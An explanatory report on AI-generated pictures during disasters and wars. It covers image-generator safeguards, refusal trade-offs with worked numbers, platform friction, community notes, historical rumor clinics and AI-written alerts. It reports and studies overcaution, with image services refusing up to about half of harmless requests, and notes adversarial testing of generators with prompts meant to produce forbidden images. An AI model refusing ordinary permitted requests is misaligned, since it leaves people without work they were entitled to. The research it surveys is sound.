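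The photograph column matters most for crisis images. Its figures are low, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign of stronger safeguards. But the documentary photographs from GPT-Image-2 still scored 3.99 out of 5 on average, which suggests that the generator delivered many pictures that fell just short of the full claim. A photograph can show a ruined dam, but it usually needs a caption to say that the mayor had ignored a warning, and the person posting it can write that caption without AI.

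The check-first instruction drew on information already in the OpenAI and Google models. It worked worst on Grok, which had identified only slightly more than half of the claims as false. In a disaster, the model may have no information to check a claim against. Ye and colleagues deliberately excluded claims whose truth was unsettled, and a claim like "the bridge has fallen" is unsettled until someone reaches the bridge.

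When OpenAI's staff ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through ChatGPT Images 2.5, only 1.09% got a forbidden image through to the user. This result seems to conflict with the tests above. The model is newer, but the main difference is probably in what each test counts. OpenAI's system card has categories for sexual content, gore and politics, among others, but none for false news about disasters. A non-graphic picture of a flood that never happened could therefore pass as safe in OpenAI's test but count as a success in Ye and colleagues' test.

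### Misleading images prevented and harmless requests refused

Companies could refuse more requests, but they would also turn away more people with harmless ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image services with 1,800 harmless requests that contained alarming words or subjects. The services refused between 2% and 51.7% of them. Services that were better at preventing harmful images tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 18.5% through its developer interface and 51.7% on the ChatGPT website, so the rate depended on more than the underlying model.

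Some refusals made little sense. A request for a video-game scene about planning smuggling routes was refused, while a request for a realistic version was accepted. Newer generators may do better. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult requests, so the rates for everyday requests should be lower.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of refusals. Suppose that in the week of the flood a generator receives 100,000 requests for realistic disaster scenes. 97,000 are harmless, 2,000 come from well-meaning people whose pictures others will later mistake for photographs, and 1,000 come from deceivers. The filter refuses 20% of the harmless requests, 40% of the well-meaning ones and 50% of the deceptive ones. It refuses deceivers only moderately more often because the requests look so similar.

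- Harmless requests refused: 97,000 × 0.20 = 19,400
- Well-meaning but later misread images blocked: 2,000 × 0.40 = 800
- Deceptive images blocked: 1,000 × 0.50 = 500

The filter therefore blocks 1,300 misleading images and refuses about 15 harmless requests for each one blocked. Blocking an image may not help if the person then uses another generator or posts an old photograph of a different flood, since either could mislead just as many people. The next table shows how the results change with the share of refused users who do this.

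| Share who turn elsewhere: harmless / well-meaning / deceptive | Misleading images prevented | Harmless users left without a picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% / 0% | 800 + 500 = 1,300 | 19,400 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 720 + 100 = 820 | 17,460 |
| 50% / 50% / 95% | 400 + 25 = 425 | 9,700 |
| 80% / 80% / 95% | 160 + 25 = 185 | 3,880 |

In the second row, 720 of the 820 prevented images, or 88%, would have come from well-meaning people. The filter is better at spotting deceivers, but it prevents little deception because most deceivers go elsewhere. The table counts all images equally, which overstates the filter's benefit if the most determined deceivers also reach the largest audiences.

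A narrower filter would change the result more than any row of the table. Suppose it applied only to photorealistic scenes of a named place during an emergency there, and refused 2% of the harmless requests, 30% of the well-meaning ones and 40% of the deceptive ones. It would block 1,000 misleading images instead of 1,300, but refuse only 1,940 harmless requests instead of 19,400. People create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*. At that volume, if OpenAI wrongly refused one request for every thousand images, it would turn away about 3 million requests a week.

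### Helping with part of the request

A company that refuses to generate a convincing photograph could give the volunteer a drawing of the rescue instead, which few people would mistake for a news picture. A drawn tribute could still move people, as Bünzli and Eppler's schematic flood picture did.

When given prompts designed to produce forbidden images, OpenAI's system already returns an acceptable picture more often (77%) than no picture (21.9%). The system card does not report whether an ordinary user would be satisfied with the substitute. Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless requests so that services would accept them. Refusals fell, but only 44% of requests that touched on crime kept their original meaning. Someone who gets the wrong picture may be as likely to go elsewhere as someone who gets none.

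When an image generator makes a drawing instead of the photograph a user requested, it may help to say so. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) is a user study of chatbot replies that range from a flat refusal to full compliance. It defines partial compliance as general information that creates an "illusion of compliance", with no sign that the chatbot is holding anything back. Swapping a photograph for a drawing without telling the user would be similar. A sentence of explanation, such as "people may take a realistic version for news of tonight's flood", would tell the volunteer about a risk they might not have considered.

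Another option is to put a caption inside the picture. Small watermarks have not always stopped people from taking generated images as real. Full Fact's *Image of blue-roofed house which survived LA fires is almost certainly AI* describes a picture of an untouched house that people shared as a photograph during the Los Angeles fires, although it had Grok's watermark in the corner. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos that drew millions of views with the watermark still on them, and many viewers seemed to believe them. A line of plain text across the picture, such as "Illustration, not a photograph of the flood", should be harder to miss, but these cases do not test it.

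Many people who ask for a sharper picture of a suspect don't know that the software invents detail. A warning could tell them so before they share the result, though there seems to be no published trial of such a warning. Refusal is the better choice for a request to "unmask" someone, like the one after the Minneapolis shooting.

The generator could also point users to verified pictures. In the closest evidence, which concerns speech, *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) found that ChatGPT Voice produced false audio claims in 45% of tests and Gemini Live in 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. The paper attributes Alexa+'s refusals to its access to accurate news sources. Such access may help a system recognise a false claim, but the finding does not show that a person who wanted a picture will accept a link instead. In the first hours of a disaster, there may also be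 no verified picture to link to.

### Whom a refusal stops

In the flooded town, a refusal directly affects only the people who ask a company's generator for a picture. The aunt who forwards a screenshot never uses the generator, though she would have nothing to forward if a refusal had stopped the original from being made. An open-maker will often accept a drawing or a caption instead, but a deceiver has a strong reason to look for another tool. People can't learn whether the bridge still stands from a refusal or a substitute, unless the company adds a link to reliable news. Refusals hinder people such as the safety officer, whose poster might have persuaded someone to pack a bag.

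Supporters of refusals argue that casual users will not try another generator. This is plausible for someone who makes an image on impulse and has little at stake. A refusal might have ended Weber's attempt to go viral, or he might have opened Grok. Nobody appears to have measured what users do after a refusal. A company could partly test this by randomly giving some users a refusal and others a drawing with an explanation, then asking both groups a day later what they had posted.

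Critics reply that refusals burden honest users while deceivers switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's checks. Wu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 as a current example. OpenAI itself stressed that people make and share AI videos with "many different tools", in a reply published in the Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*. When OpenAI relaxed its image rules in 2025, its employee Joanne Jang argued for user freedom in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She compared an overcautious model to a ship that stays in harbour and objected that "that's not what ships or models are for". OpenAI also has a commercial interest in refusing less, though that does not make the argument wrong.

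Several fakes of Maduro's arrest contained Google watermarks, which suggests that some people who pass off fakes as real use the most convenient generator. A refusal would at least slow them down, though the critics are right that deceivers can switch to another generator.

In the worked example, well-meaning people requested most of the images that were prevented, and a drawing or a prominent caption would suit many of them well enough. Outright refusal is easier to justify for a narrower set of requests, such as photorealistic scenes of a named, ongoing disaster, where a misleading picture could affect whether people evacuate.

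## Slowing and correcting the spread on platforms

After someone posts a synthetic picture, the platform can still affect how far it spreads. Some measures add *friction*, meaning they slow sharing or add a step to it without forbidding it. Others reduce the picture's audience, the poster's income or people's belief in the picture.

| Measure | When it acts | What someone has to find out first |
|---|---|---|
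| Question about accuracy | Before a user shares anything | Nothing |
| Warning on a post | When a user is about to share that post | That the post is synthetic or unverified |
| Forwarding limit | While a user is sharing | Nothing, or how often people have already forwarded the message |
| Reduced ranking | Before more people see the post | That the post is probably misleading |
| Loss of income | When the platform pays the poster | That the post breaks the payment rules |
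| Note or fact-check | After people have seen the post | What is wrong with it |

An accuracy question or a forwarding limit can work in the first minutes of an emergency, because neither requires anyone to check the picture first. Readers can learn from a note what is wrong with the picture, but most of the sharing may be over by the time the note appears.

### A question before sharing

The 2021 study of inattention by Pennycook, Rand and colleagues also tested accuracy prompts on Twitter, now X. As *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains, the researchers chose users who had shared articles from Breitbart and Infowars, two right-wing American sites that publish misleading content. Bots with harmless names such as CookingBot followed these users, and anyone who followed a bot back received a private message asking how accurate a neutral headline was. The researchers randomised the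 date of the message so they could compare people who had received it with those who had not yet. Few users replied, but they shared news from more trustworthy sources in the 24 hours after the message.

This test measured what people actually posted, which surveys cannot do. But it rated the reputation of news sites, so it provides little evidence about whether people became more careful with pictures.

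In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined all 20 survey experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 American participants. Prompts to consider accuracy reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by 10% and made no significant difference for true ones. Asking people to rate the accuracy of a single headline reduced their willingness to share false ones by about 8%, and adding further prompts roughly doubled that reduction.

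The effects are smaller on real platforms. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two experiments that delivered the prompts as advertisements. In the first, Meta's researchers randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users to see either ordinary advertisements or about three accuracy prompts each over three weeks. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the proportion who shared any in the hour after the first prompt fell by 2.6%, which the reported figures imply was a fall from about 219 to 213 people in every 10,000. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect.

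The second experiment covered 75,763 Twitter users. The treatment group saw almost three prompts a day for more than a week, and the control group saw none. Among active users who had recently shared low-quality content, the probability of sharing more of it fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. Repeating the prompt may therefore help, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to prove it.

Even very large field tests can mislead. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* describes two studies that targeted 967,640 users of X with either a video about emotional manipulation or a control video. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people shared, which they blamed on the large amount of noise added by the way X matches advertisements to users. They also found that measuring over one hour, six hours or a day could produce opposite results that each looked statistically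 significant. This calls for caution about the one-hour result on Facebook, though Meta's sample was far larger and its researchers directly controlled who saw what.

Accuracy prompts work best on claims that people would doubt if they stopped to think. Across 15 of the survey experiments, the prompts reduced sharing most for the least plausible headlines. The girl in the puppy image had malformed fingers, which a user might notice after being asked about accuracy. Ian Weber's fake of Maduro's arrest looked like a news photograph of a real event, so someone who stopped to think about it might have shared it with even more confidence.

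In 2020 the psychologist Lisa Fazio tested a more demanding pause, in which people had to explain how they knew that a headline was true or false. They were less willing to share false headlines, but no less willing to share true ones. In an emergency, though, many users would probably type anything to get past the question. Facebook has also encouraged people to open an article before sharing it, but a picture has no article to open. Someone who sincerely believes a fake picture of a bridge collapsed in a river may look at it again and find it just as convincing.

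### A warning on a particular post

A warning can give users information that they would not get from looking at a post again before sharing it. In 2021 TikTok began asking users whether they were sure they wanted to share a video that fact-checkers had reviewed but could not verify. Meta may show a pop-up to people who try to reshare a post that it has labelled as manipulated media. These warnings depend on someone labelling the post in time, which did not happen in one wartime case.

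On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, with text over it presenting it as live from the Israeli city of Haifa. The post drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, according to *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta's automated systems did not pass the reports to a human reviewer. Software queued the post for outside fact-checkers the day it was posted, but they never reached it because Meta flags more posts than they can check.

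In *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), Meta defends leaving the video up. Meta removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and decided this video did not qualify. The Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove it, but ruled that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label, which can trigger the pop-up. Only Meta's policy staff can apply that label. They first examined the video after the Board took up the case in November, and concluded that a label was no longer relevant or urgent.

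Meta had activated its crisis protocol for the war, but this did not change its automated moderation. The Board recommended faster ways to apply the high-risk labels and a way to look for dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners to report it. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS said the ruling's impact would depend on Meta's response.

The people behind the page were probably not well-meaning. The Board saw obvious signs of deception and asked Meta about them. Meta then investigated and disabled three accounts for abuses such as misrepresenting their owners' identity. A pop-up would have been most useful to viewers who believed the video and were about to share it. Several comments under the post noted that it was AI-generated, but people can share a video without reading the comments.

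### Limits on forwarding

The operator of an encrypted messaging service cannot read users' messages, so it cannot attach a warning to a particular false picture. It can still limit how many chats a user forwards a message to at once. WhatsApp introduced such limits in 2018 and tightened them in 2020 for messages that had already been forwarded many times.

An invented example shows why a limit can do more than slow a picture down. Suppose each person who forwards the picture of the fallen bridge sends it to 20 others, and one in ten of them forwards it again. If nobody receives it twice:

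- With 20 recipients, each forwarder produces 20 × 0.1 = 2 new forwarders. After ten rounds, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new forwarders in that round alone.
- With a limit of five recipients, each forwarder produces 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 new forwarders. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 2, so the picture soon stops spreading.

The forwarding limit can slow the spread even if the aunt in the flooded town still believes the picture is real, as long as she finds it too much trouble to forward it again to the people she left out. Someone determined to reach all 20 can forward it four times.

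A deliberate deceiver can also start from many accounts. With 200 accounts and the same limit, the deceiver sends the picture directly to 1,000 people, and about 400 accounts forward it in total, including the deceiver's own. The limit still keeps the spread from sustaining itself, so the deceiver has to keep adding accounts to reach more people. Large groups weaken the limit for everyone, because a group of several hundred people may count as one chat.

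### Showing a post to fewer people

A platform can rank a post lower, so that fewer users see it, without the poster's agreement or knowledge. This should therefore work about as well on posts by Amy Kremer, who had decided that the origin of the picture of the girl with the puppy didn't matter, as on posts by someone who believed the picture was real.

Platforms are inconsistent about demoting misleading posts. Outside the United States, a "false" rating from Meta's fact-checkers can reduce a post's distribution, and some of Meta's systems temporarily demote suspicious posts that are waiting for a check. Meta's labels for manipulated media do not affect ranking. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that neither Meta nor X automatically reduces the reach of a post that has received a community note. Some members of the Oversight Board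 thought that a label without demotion was inadequate during an armed conflict.

Temporary demotion is attractive in a disaster because it slows a picture during the hours when it would spread fastest. However, mistakes are harder to notice with demotion than with any other measure. If software wrongly demotes a video from a man on a roof, he still sees his post as usual and does not know that few other people can see it.

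Altered copies can also escape a fact-checker's rating. Agence France-Presse had already rated a very similar Haifa video as false, but Meta applies ratings only to identical or nearly identical posts. The Board suggested that the added text might have prevented a match. Crisis pictures often circulate in several versions, and the picture of the girl with the puppy had at least three. Broader matching would catch more copies, but it could also demote a fact-checker's post that shows the fake to expose it.

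### Taking away the income

On 3 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, X announced that people it pays for their posts would lose those payments for 90 days if they posted an AI-generated war video without disclosing that AI made it. A further violation ends the payments permanently. X relies on Community Notes and on traces left by AI tools to find the videos, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026).

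The rule applies only to people X pays, and only to AI videos of armed conflict. It does not cover a fake video of an earthquake or a still picture of an air strike. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI Generated War Footage* (2026) points out that accounts can keep sharing the videos without being paid.

X has since replaced the payment program. Pavithran's *New rules revealed* reports that X's head of creators, Allegra Jacchia, said the old program's incentives had become "misaligned" because some people were reusing other people's material to earn money. The terms of X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, which opened in September 2026, keep the rule on war videos. They also exclude posts on any subject, including disasters, that contain misleading content or have a helpful Community Note. Copied and reuploaded clips earn nothing, which should discourage people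 from recycling old flood footage but might push some of them to generate new clips.

These rules are aimed at attention-seekers, and they are a real threat to people who earn money from X. To be paid, an applicant needs at least 500 verified followers, 500,000 views from verified users within 90 days and proof of identity, so someone who loses a paid account cannot quickly open another. But Weber had fewer than 78 followers when he posted his picture of Maduro, and he had no income from X to lose. The same is true of someone who shares a picture out of grief. Other platforms may also pay for the same clip. The page that posted the Haifa video was eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars program until Meta removed it.

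X does not appear to have published a test of whether the rule reduced the number of fake war videos. It could compare how often paid and unpaid accounts posted them before and after 3 March. If the rule worked, the number should have fallen further among paid accounts.

### What a late note can still prevent

Suppose 10,000 people will eventually share the picture of the fallen bridge and the rate of sharing halves every three hours. Half the shares then happen in the first three hours, a quarter in the next three, and so on. The fraction still to come after *t* hours is:

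fraction left = (1/2)^(t/3)

Suppose also that a note reduces later sharing by 46%, close to the effect that researchers have measured on X.

| Note appears after | Fraction left | Shares still to come | Shares the note prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 79% | 7,937 | 3,651 |
| 6 hours | 25% | 2,500 | 1,150 |
| 15 hours | 3% | 313 | 144 |

A note added after one hour prevents about 25 times as many shares as the same note added after fifteen hours. Even a note that stopped all further sharing would prevent only 313 shares if it were added after fifteen hours.

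The 46% figure comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They followed 40,078 posts on X from the spring of 2023 for which users had proposed a note. X eventually displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a combination of several posts whose notes never appeared and which, taken together, had gained views, likes, replies and reposts at a similar pace. They measured the note's effect as the difference between the two over the next 48 hours.

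After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than in the comparison and likes were 44.1% lower. Views fell by only 13.5%, so many people still saw the posts but chose not to share them. Over the posts' whole lives, reposts fell by 11.6%, which, compared with the 46.1% drop after a note, implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the notes appeared.

The same calculation works for faster and slower notes.

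| Note appeared after | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts | Implied fraction still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

These posts faded more slowly than the invented picture of the bridge, which would have received 6% of its shares after the first 12 hours. Posts that get a late note may be unusual, however, because people have less reason to write one for a forgotten post. Notes that appeared after more than 47 hours had no clear effect on reposts, but views rose by 13.6%, possibly because the note drew attention to an old post.

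Since 2023, X has sped up the system's calculations and enabled it to attach an existing note automatically to other posts with the same image. The second change could help greatly with crisis pictures, since someone who posts a known fake a day later may get the note at once. But people still need time to write and rate the first note. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found a median delay of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Almost 88% of the notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. If a note on an emergency picture took the combined 17.6 hours, less than 2% of the shares in the invented example would still be to come.

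Other studies of Community Notes seem to conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one team estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both findings could be right if notes work well on the posts that receive them but most misleading posts get one too late or not at all.

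Notes may suit synthetic pictures better than most misinformation. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by 50.7% for posts with a single image, compared with 37.9% for text-only posts. The effects were particularly large when the note's writer had flagged the media as altered. These are only associations, but readers can often confirm that a child in a picture has six fingers more easily than that a statistic is wrong.

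### How sharers respond to a correction

A community note helps sincere sharers by giving them a reason to stop. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* cites evidence that notes make people more likely to delete their misleading posts, and to do so sooner. Senator Mike Lee deleted his picture of the girl after a note appeared, but his motives are unclear, and the note did not persuade Kremer.

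Many people who share AI-generated images or video in good faith will never get a Community Note on their posts. X users can request a note for a post, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) summarises a study of 90,000 posts with such requests. Posts were more likely to get a note if others had often fact-checked the person who posted them. Someone who makes a single honest mistake is therefore less likely to get one, unless X recognises the image from somebody else's noted post. Someone who receives the image in a private chat may not see the note at all.

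Corrections can also be unpleasant for people who meant well. After a note appears, other users' replies become angrier and more disgusted. Someone who posted a prayer for a child who never existed might delete the post or defend it against people who seem to be attacking the prayer. A note that starts with what is really happening, such as where flood victims are sheltering, might be easier to accept than one that only exposes the fake. None of these studies tested that wording on disaster pictures.

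Corrections hurt deliberate deceivers less than well-meaning sharers. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that people whose posts receive notes tend to post less often but do not appear to lose a meaningful number of followers, so a deceiver can keep an audience after a correction. Deceivers can also post the next fake from another account, and a late note matters little to them if they only wanted people to believe the story for a morning.

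### Whom a pause helps and what it delays

The 2021 study attributed about half of false sharing to inattention, which a question about accuracy can reduce. People who believe a picture need a specific warning or a note, because they can't work out who made a convincing picture by thinking harder about it. These measures give people little reason to hold back a picture they already know is fake.

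A pause should therefore help inattentive, sincere sharers more than indifferent ones, and it should affect deceivers least. If every share takes an extra five seconds, the aunt has time to reconsider. A deceiver who shares a picture once from each of 200 accounts loses only about 17 minutes, and could use software to automate the wait. Extra friction for new accounts or for many shares in quick succession would hinder the deceiver more, but it would also hinder a resident who joins during the flood to look for missing relatives.

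These pauses don't help people find out whether the bridge is open, so those who decide against sharing one picture may share the next.

The main drawback of putting a warning on all unverified content is that it would also appear on true posts. In the first hour of a flood, nearly every useful report is unverified, including "the water has reached Mill Street" and "my mother is on the roof". People might soon ignore the warning, or they might hesitate to share an appeal that rescuers need to see.

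The forwarding example shows how large the delay could be. Suppose the message is a true warning that a dam is failing, and 30% of recipients forward it because it is so urgent. If each forwarder sends it to 20 people, six of them forward it in turn, and the fifth round has 6⁵ = 7,776 new forwarders. With a limit of five recipients, each forwarder leads to an average of only 1.5 more, and the fifth round has about eight. If a round takes ten minutes, the limit would keep the warning from thousands of people in the first hour. Some people would get round the limit by forwarding the message several times, so the real difference would be smaller.

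Exempting official accounts from a limit would protect a warning from the dam's operators, but not an appeal that someone trapped upstairs posts from an ordinary account. Accuracy questions would do much less harm. In the Facebook experiment, they had no significant effect on the number of other posts people shared, so a platform could show them in the first hour with little risk to true warnings. They would prevent far fewer false posts than a strict limit might, but a user who has seen the water rising can answer the question at once and send the message.

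## Supplying the missing information

Research on rumor suggests that finding out what people want to know and telling them is a more direct remedy than slowing them down. If Shibutani was right that people improvise news when they want more than trusted sources supply, a quick and credible answer should make them less likely to rely on an AI-generated image.

Such answers are often missing. In *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026), Amber Silver of the University at Albany says that people caught in extreme weather urgently need facts but have almost no way to get reliable ones.

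### From a question to a usable answer

In the flooded town, the council offered one line of advice until dawn. It could have done more in five steps.

1. *Notice the question.* Staff read local posts and log phone calls to learn what people are asking. A hundred posts with different pictures may all come down to "is the bridge still there?" Software can help with the sorting. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a system that filters and categorises disaster reports for emergency staff.
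2. *State what is known and what is not.* This can happen within minutes, before anyone has reached the bridge.
3. *Send someone to look.* A police officer, an engineer or a resident with a view of the river will do.
4. *Publish a picture with its time and place.* Both should be written inside the picture, so that a screenshot keeps them.
5. *Repeat the answer where people are asking.* That may mean local radio, neighbourhood chat groups and a notice on the shelter door as well as the council's website.

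The council's messages might then look like this.

| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 21:10 | "We don't yet know if the bridge is standing. Keep away from it. A crew is on its way. Next update at 22:00." |
| 22:00 | "The crew can't get past the church because of deep water. Next update at 22:30." |
| 22:30 | "The bridge is standing but closed. Photo: 22:20, from the east bank, facing the church." |

The first message would still be true if the bridge turned out to have fallen. It also tells people when to expect more, which gives them a reason to wait. By 22:30, anyone who receives a synthetic picture of the bridge in the river has something to compare it with. The council should announce the reopening just as prominently. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends that authorities give an "all clear" as deliberately as the original warning.

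### Wartime rumor clinics

American newspapers tried something similar during the Second World War. The Boston Herald started a column called "Rumor Clinic" in March 1942, and more than 40 newspapers and magazines in the United States and Canada ran such clinics, according to Smithsonian magazine's *World War II ‘Rumor Clinics’ Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*. The public sent in rumors, reporters or volunteers investigated the most persistent ones, and the newspaper printed the results, often on the front page.

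The New England Historical Society's *The Boston Herald Rumor Clinic of World War II* says that Boston also had 300 "morale wardens", including bartenders, waitresses and insurance salesmen, who listened for rumors. It reports that the activist Frances Sweeney traced one rumor back through two artists to a union official who had told it in a bar. She then took the rumor to the editor of an Italian-language newspaper, who printed a refutation. Some people who had heard the rumor might never have seen an answer in the Herald.

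It is unclear whether the clinics reduced rumors. Allport and Postman wrote that this was hard to measure, but they thought the clinics had made people more "rumor conscious". Comparing cities with and without a clinic would have been a better test than their general impression.

Some critics complained that the columns brought rumors to a larger audience. The US government instead published large amounts of factual information and rarely mentioned the rumors this was meant to counter. Repeating the claim that the bridge has fallen helps people who have heard it recognize the answer, but it may also introduce the claim to others. The council can mention a fake picture with little added harm if thousands have already seen it, but if only fifty have, it would do better to report the state of the bridge and leave the picture out.

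Facts also counter some rumors better than others. Allport and Postman sorted 1,000 rumors from the summer of 1942 and classed 65.9% as attempts to turn people against a group, such as Jews, Black Americans or the British, and only 25.4% as expressions of fear. Allport later doubted that exposing a rumor changed any deeply rooted prejudice.

### Rumor-control centres

After the riots of the 1960s, at least 97 American cities set up telephone lines that residents could call to check rumors, according to CityLab (2015). In the Civil Rights Mediation Oral History Project's *How did you control rumors?*, Manuel Salinas, who worked on such a line for the federal Community Relations Service, said a typical question was whether fifty cars were really coming down the highway.

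*Rumor Control During Civil Disorders* (Webb, 1969) describes Chicago's Rumor Central, which many cities copied. When someone called about a rumor, an operator first checked a wall map and a blackboard that showed confirmed incidents. If neither had the answer, the operator sent a written request to a researcher, who checked with the police, the fire department or staff on the streets. Staff also phoned random residents of a block to ask what they could see. Staff then called the person back, and every operator received new facts within two or three minutes.

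Rumor Central had only two telephone lines when an assassin killed Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. Thousands of people called, and some waited for hours. The centre eventually opened ten lines. It reportedly took more than 35,000 calls in the week after the assassination, according to Smithsonian magazine. Even if all ten lines had been busy day and night for the whole week, that would have allowed less than three minutes per call:

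10 lines × 7 days × 1,440 minutes ÷ 35,000 calls ≈ 2.9 minutes

A council can now answer everyone with one post, but its staff still have to do the checking.

Webb calls Rumor Central a success without measuring its effect on rumors. The centre's supervisor told Webb that only "the bald truth, good or bad" could defeat a rumor. Yet Webb also suggests that officials should spread "rumors" of peace and quiet. Webb praises Mayor John Lindsay for saying that New York was calm after King's death when there had been violence, and reports that many observers thought Lindsay's statement had probably prevented further arson and looting. Even if they were right, residents who had seen the violence had good reason to doubt the mayor's next statement.

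The records from Detroit are better. In the history thesis *Det(riot)ers*, Pimentel (2020) used the call logs of a centre that Detroit opened in March 1968, when a strike had closed the city's two main newspapers.

| Period | Average calls per day |
|---|---|
| 13–19 March 1968 | 118 |
| 22 March–3 April | 42.5 |
| 7 April, three days after King's assassination | 1,399 (single day) |
| 14–30 April | 21.2 |
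| May–July | 16.8 |
| August–December | 1.3 |
| 1969 | 2.2 |

Calls rose sharply after events that people wanted to understand. On 5 April, for example, a caller asked about fires on 12th Street and a possible curfew. Staff replied that there were no fires and that the curfew was a precaution. In quieter weeks, callers more often passed on vague predictions of racial violence, which nobody could check.

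The newspapers returned on 10 August, and Pimentel thinks this helps explain why calls almost stopped. That would fit Shibutani's account, since people who can read the news have less need of a rumor line. But calls had already fallen by more than 80% between mid-March and the summer, partly because the service was no longer new. The call logs also cannot be used to tell whether the service succeeded, because people would have stopped calling if they had found answers elsewhere, if there were fewer rumors, or if they no longer trusted the centre.

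People had reasons to distrust the centre. Police officers answered the phones at night and at weekends, and some callers complained that they were abrupt. The centre's director said that most calls came from the mainly white suburbs. CityLab describes the same pattern nationally and quotes the sociologist Gary Alan Fine, who observed that people who don't trust the government are unlikely to call its rumour centre.

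In Los Angeles, two Black civil rights activists, Celes King III and Luther Fuller, founded a centre in 1968 that was independent of the city government. Its volunteers went to protests and crime scenes to see for themselves what was happening. King, judging his own project, considered it remarkably effective.

Even a trusted answer may leave people's underlying grievances unresolved. KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* (2018) criticises Seattle for trying to suppress rumors instead of addressing the racism behind the unrest. A caller who learns that there is no fire on 12th Street may still have a justified complaint about the police.

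### Official rumor pages and real pictures

Web pages are the modern counterpart of rumor clinics. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, FEMA published a page that listed common rumors and answered each one. The page addressed the claim that disaster money had gone to migrants, which some people had posted with the picture of the girl and her puppy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls FEMA's rumor pages a good start and recommends that agencies also publish digitally signed images.

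A page on FEMA's website has the same weakness as Detroit's telephone line, because people who think FEMA is lying are unlikely to consult it. It may do more good indirectly, by giving a reporter, a pastor or a worried relative something to pass on. Countering rumors also takes staff away from other tasks. After Helene, agencies had to devote precious time to countering conspiracy theories, including one that bulldozers had covered up dead bodies, according to RAND's *The Role of AI in Meeting a Great Emergency Management Challenge* (2024).

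Aerial and satellite pictures can show which roads are under water or whether a bridge is standing. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, flies over areas damaged by hurricanes and publishes the photographs online. Ordinary satellite cameras can't see through cloud, which often covers a flooded area for days. Radar can, but most people find the images hard to read. Pictures from above also seldom show whether a particular person is safe.

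The rumor clinics and telephone centres dealt mostly with spoken claims, so their history can't show whether releasing official pictures early reduces the spread of fake ones. The case of Ian Weber's fake can't show this either, because it had hours to spread before a real photograph of Maduro in custody appeared.

An agency could run a fairer test by choosing at random which towns' pictures to publish first. Suppose it has aerial pictures of twenty equally damaged towns and can check and publish only a few each hour. Researchers could compare how many false pictures of each town people shared before and after the real ones appeared. No town would wait longer on average than it does now.

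### Alerts written with AI

Many official warnings fail because people can't understand them. In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin give the example of an alert from a simulation that refers to a "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT" and tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols". A resident needs something closer to "Poisonous gas is leaking from a train. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, stay indoors."

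Officials can get help writing warnings without using generative AI. According to *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (2025), FEMA hired a university team in 2021 to build the Message Design Dashboard, which guides the writer through prompts based on research into what makes people act quickly.

A chatbot can also turn jargon into plain English, but it may add errors. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic of where high winds might strike and published it. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that the graphic was wrong. The manager had wanted local people to take the danger seriously, but the misleading image carried the authority of a public office. Most emergency agencies don't let employees use generative AI, but experts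 told Bittle that its use was probably already widespread.

Readers may not be suspicious enough of such messages. Researchers found that people often considered AI-generated emergency messages more credible than human-written ones, according to Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication. This added credibility is useful when a message is right, but it makes errors more dangerous.

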